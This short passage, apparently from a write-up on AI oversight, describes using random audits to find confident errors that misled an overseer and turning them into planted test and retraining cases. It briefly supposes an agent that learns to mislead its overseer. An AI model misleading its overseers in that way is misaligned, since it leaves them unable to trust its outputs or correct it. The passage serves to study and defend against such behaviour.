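Random audits are therefore the best source of new planted cases. Each confident error they uncover is a case that misled the overseer, whether or not the agent deliberately learned to mislead it. Engineers can write variations of these cases, use some for retraining and keep the rest for the next test.
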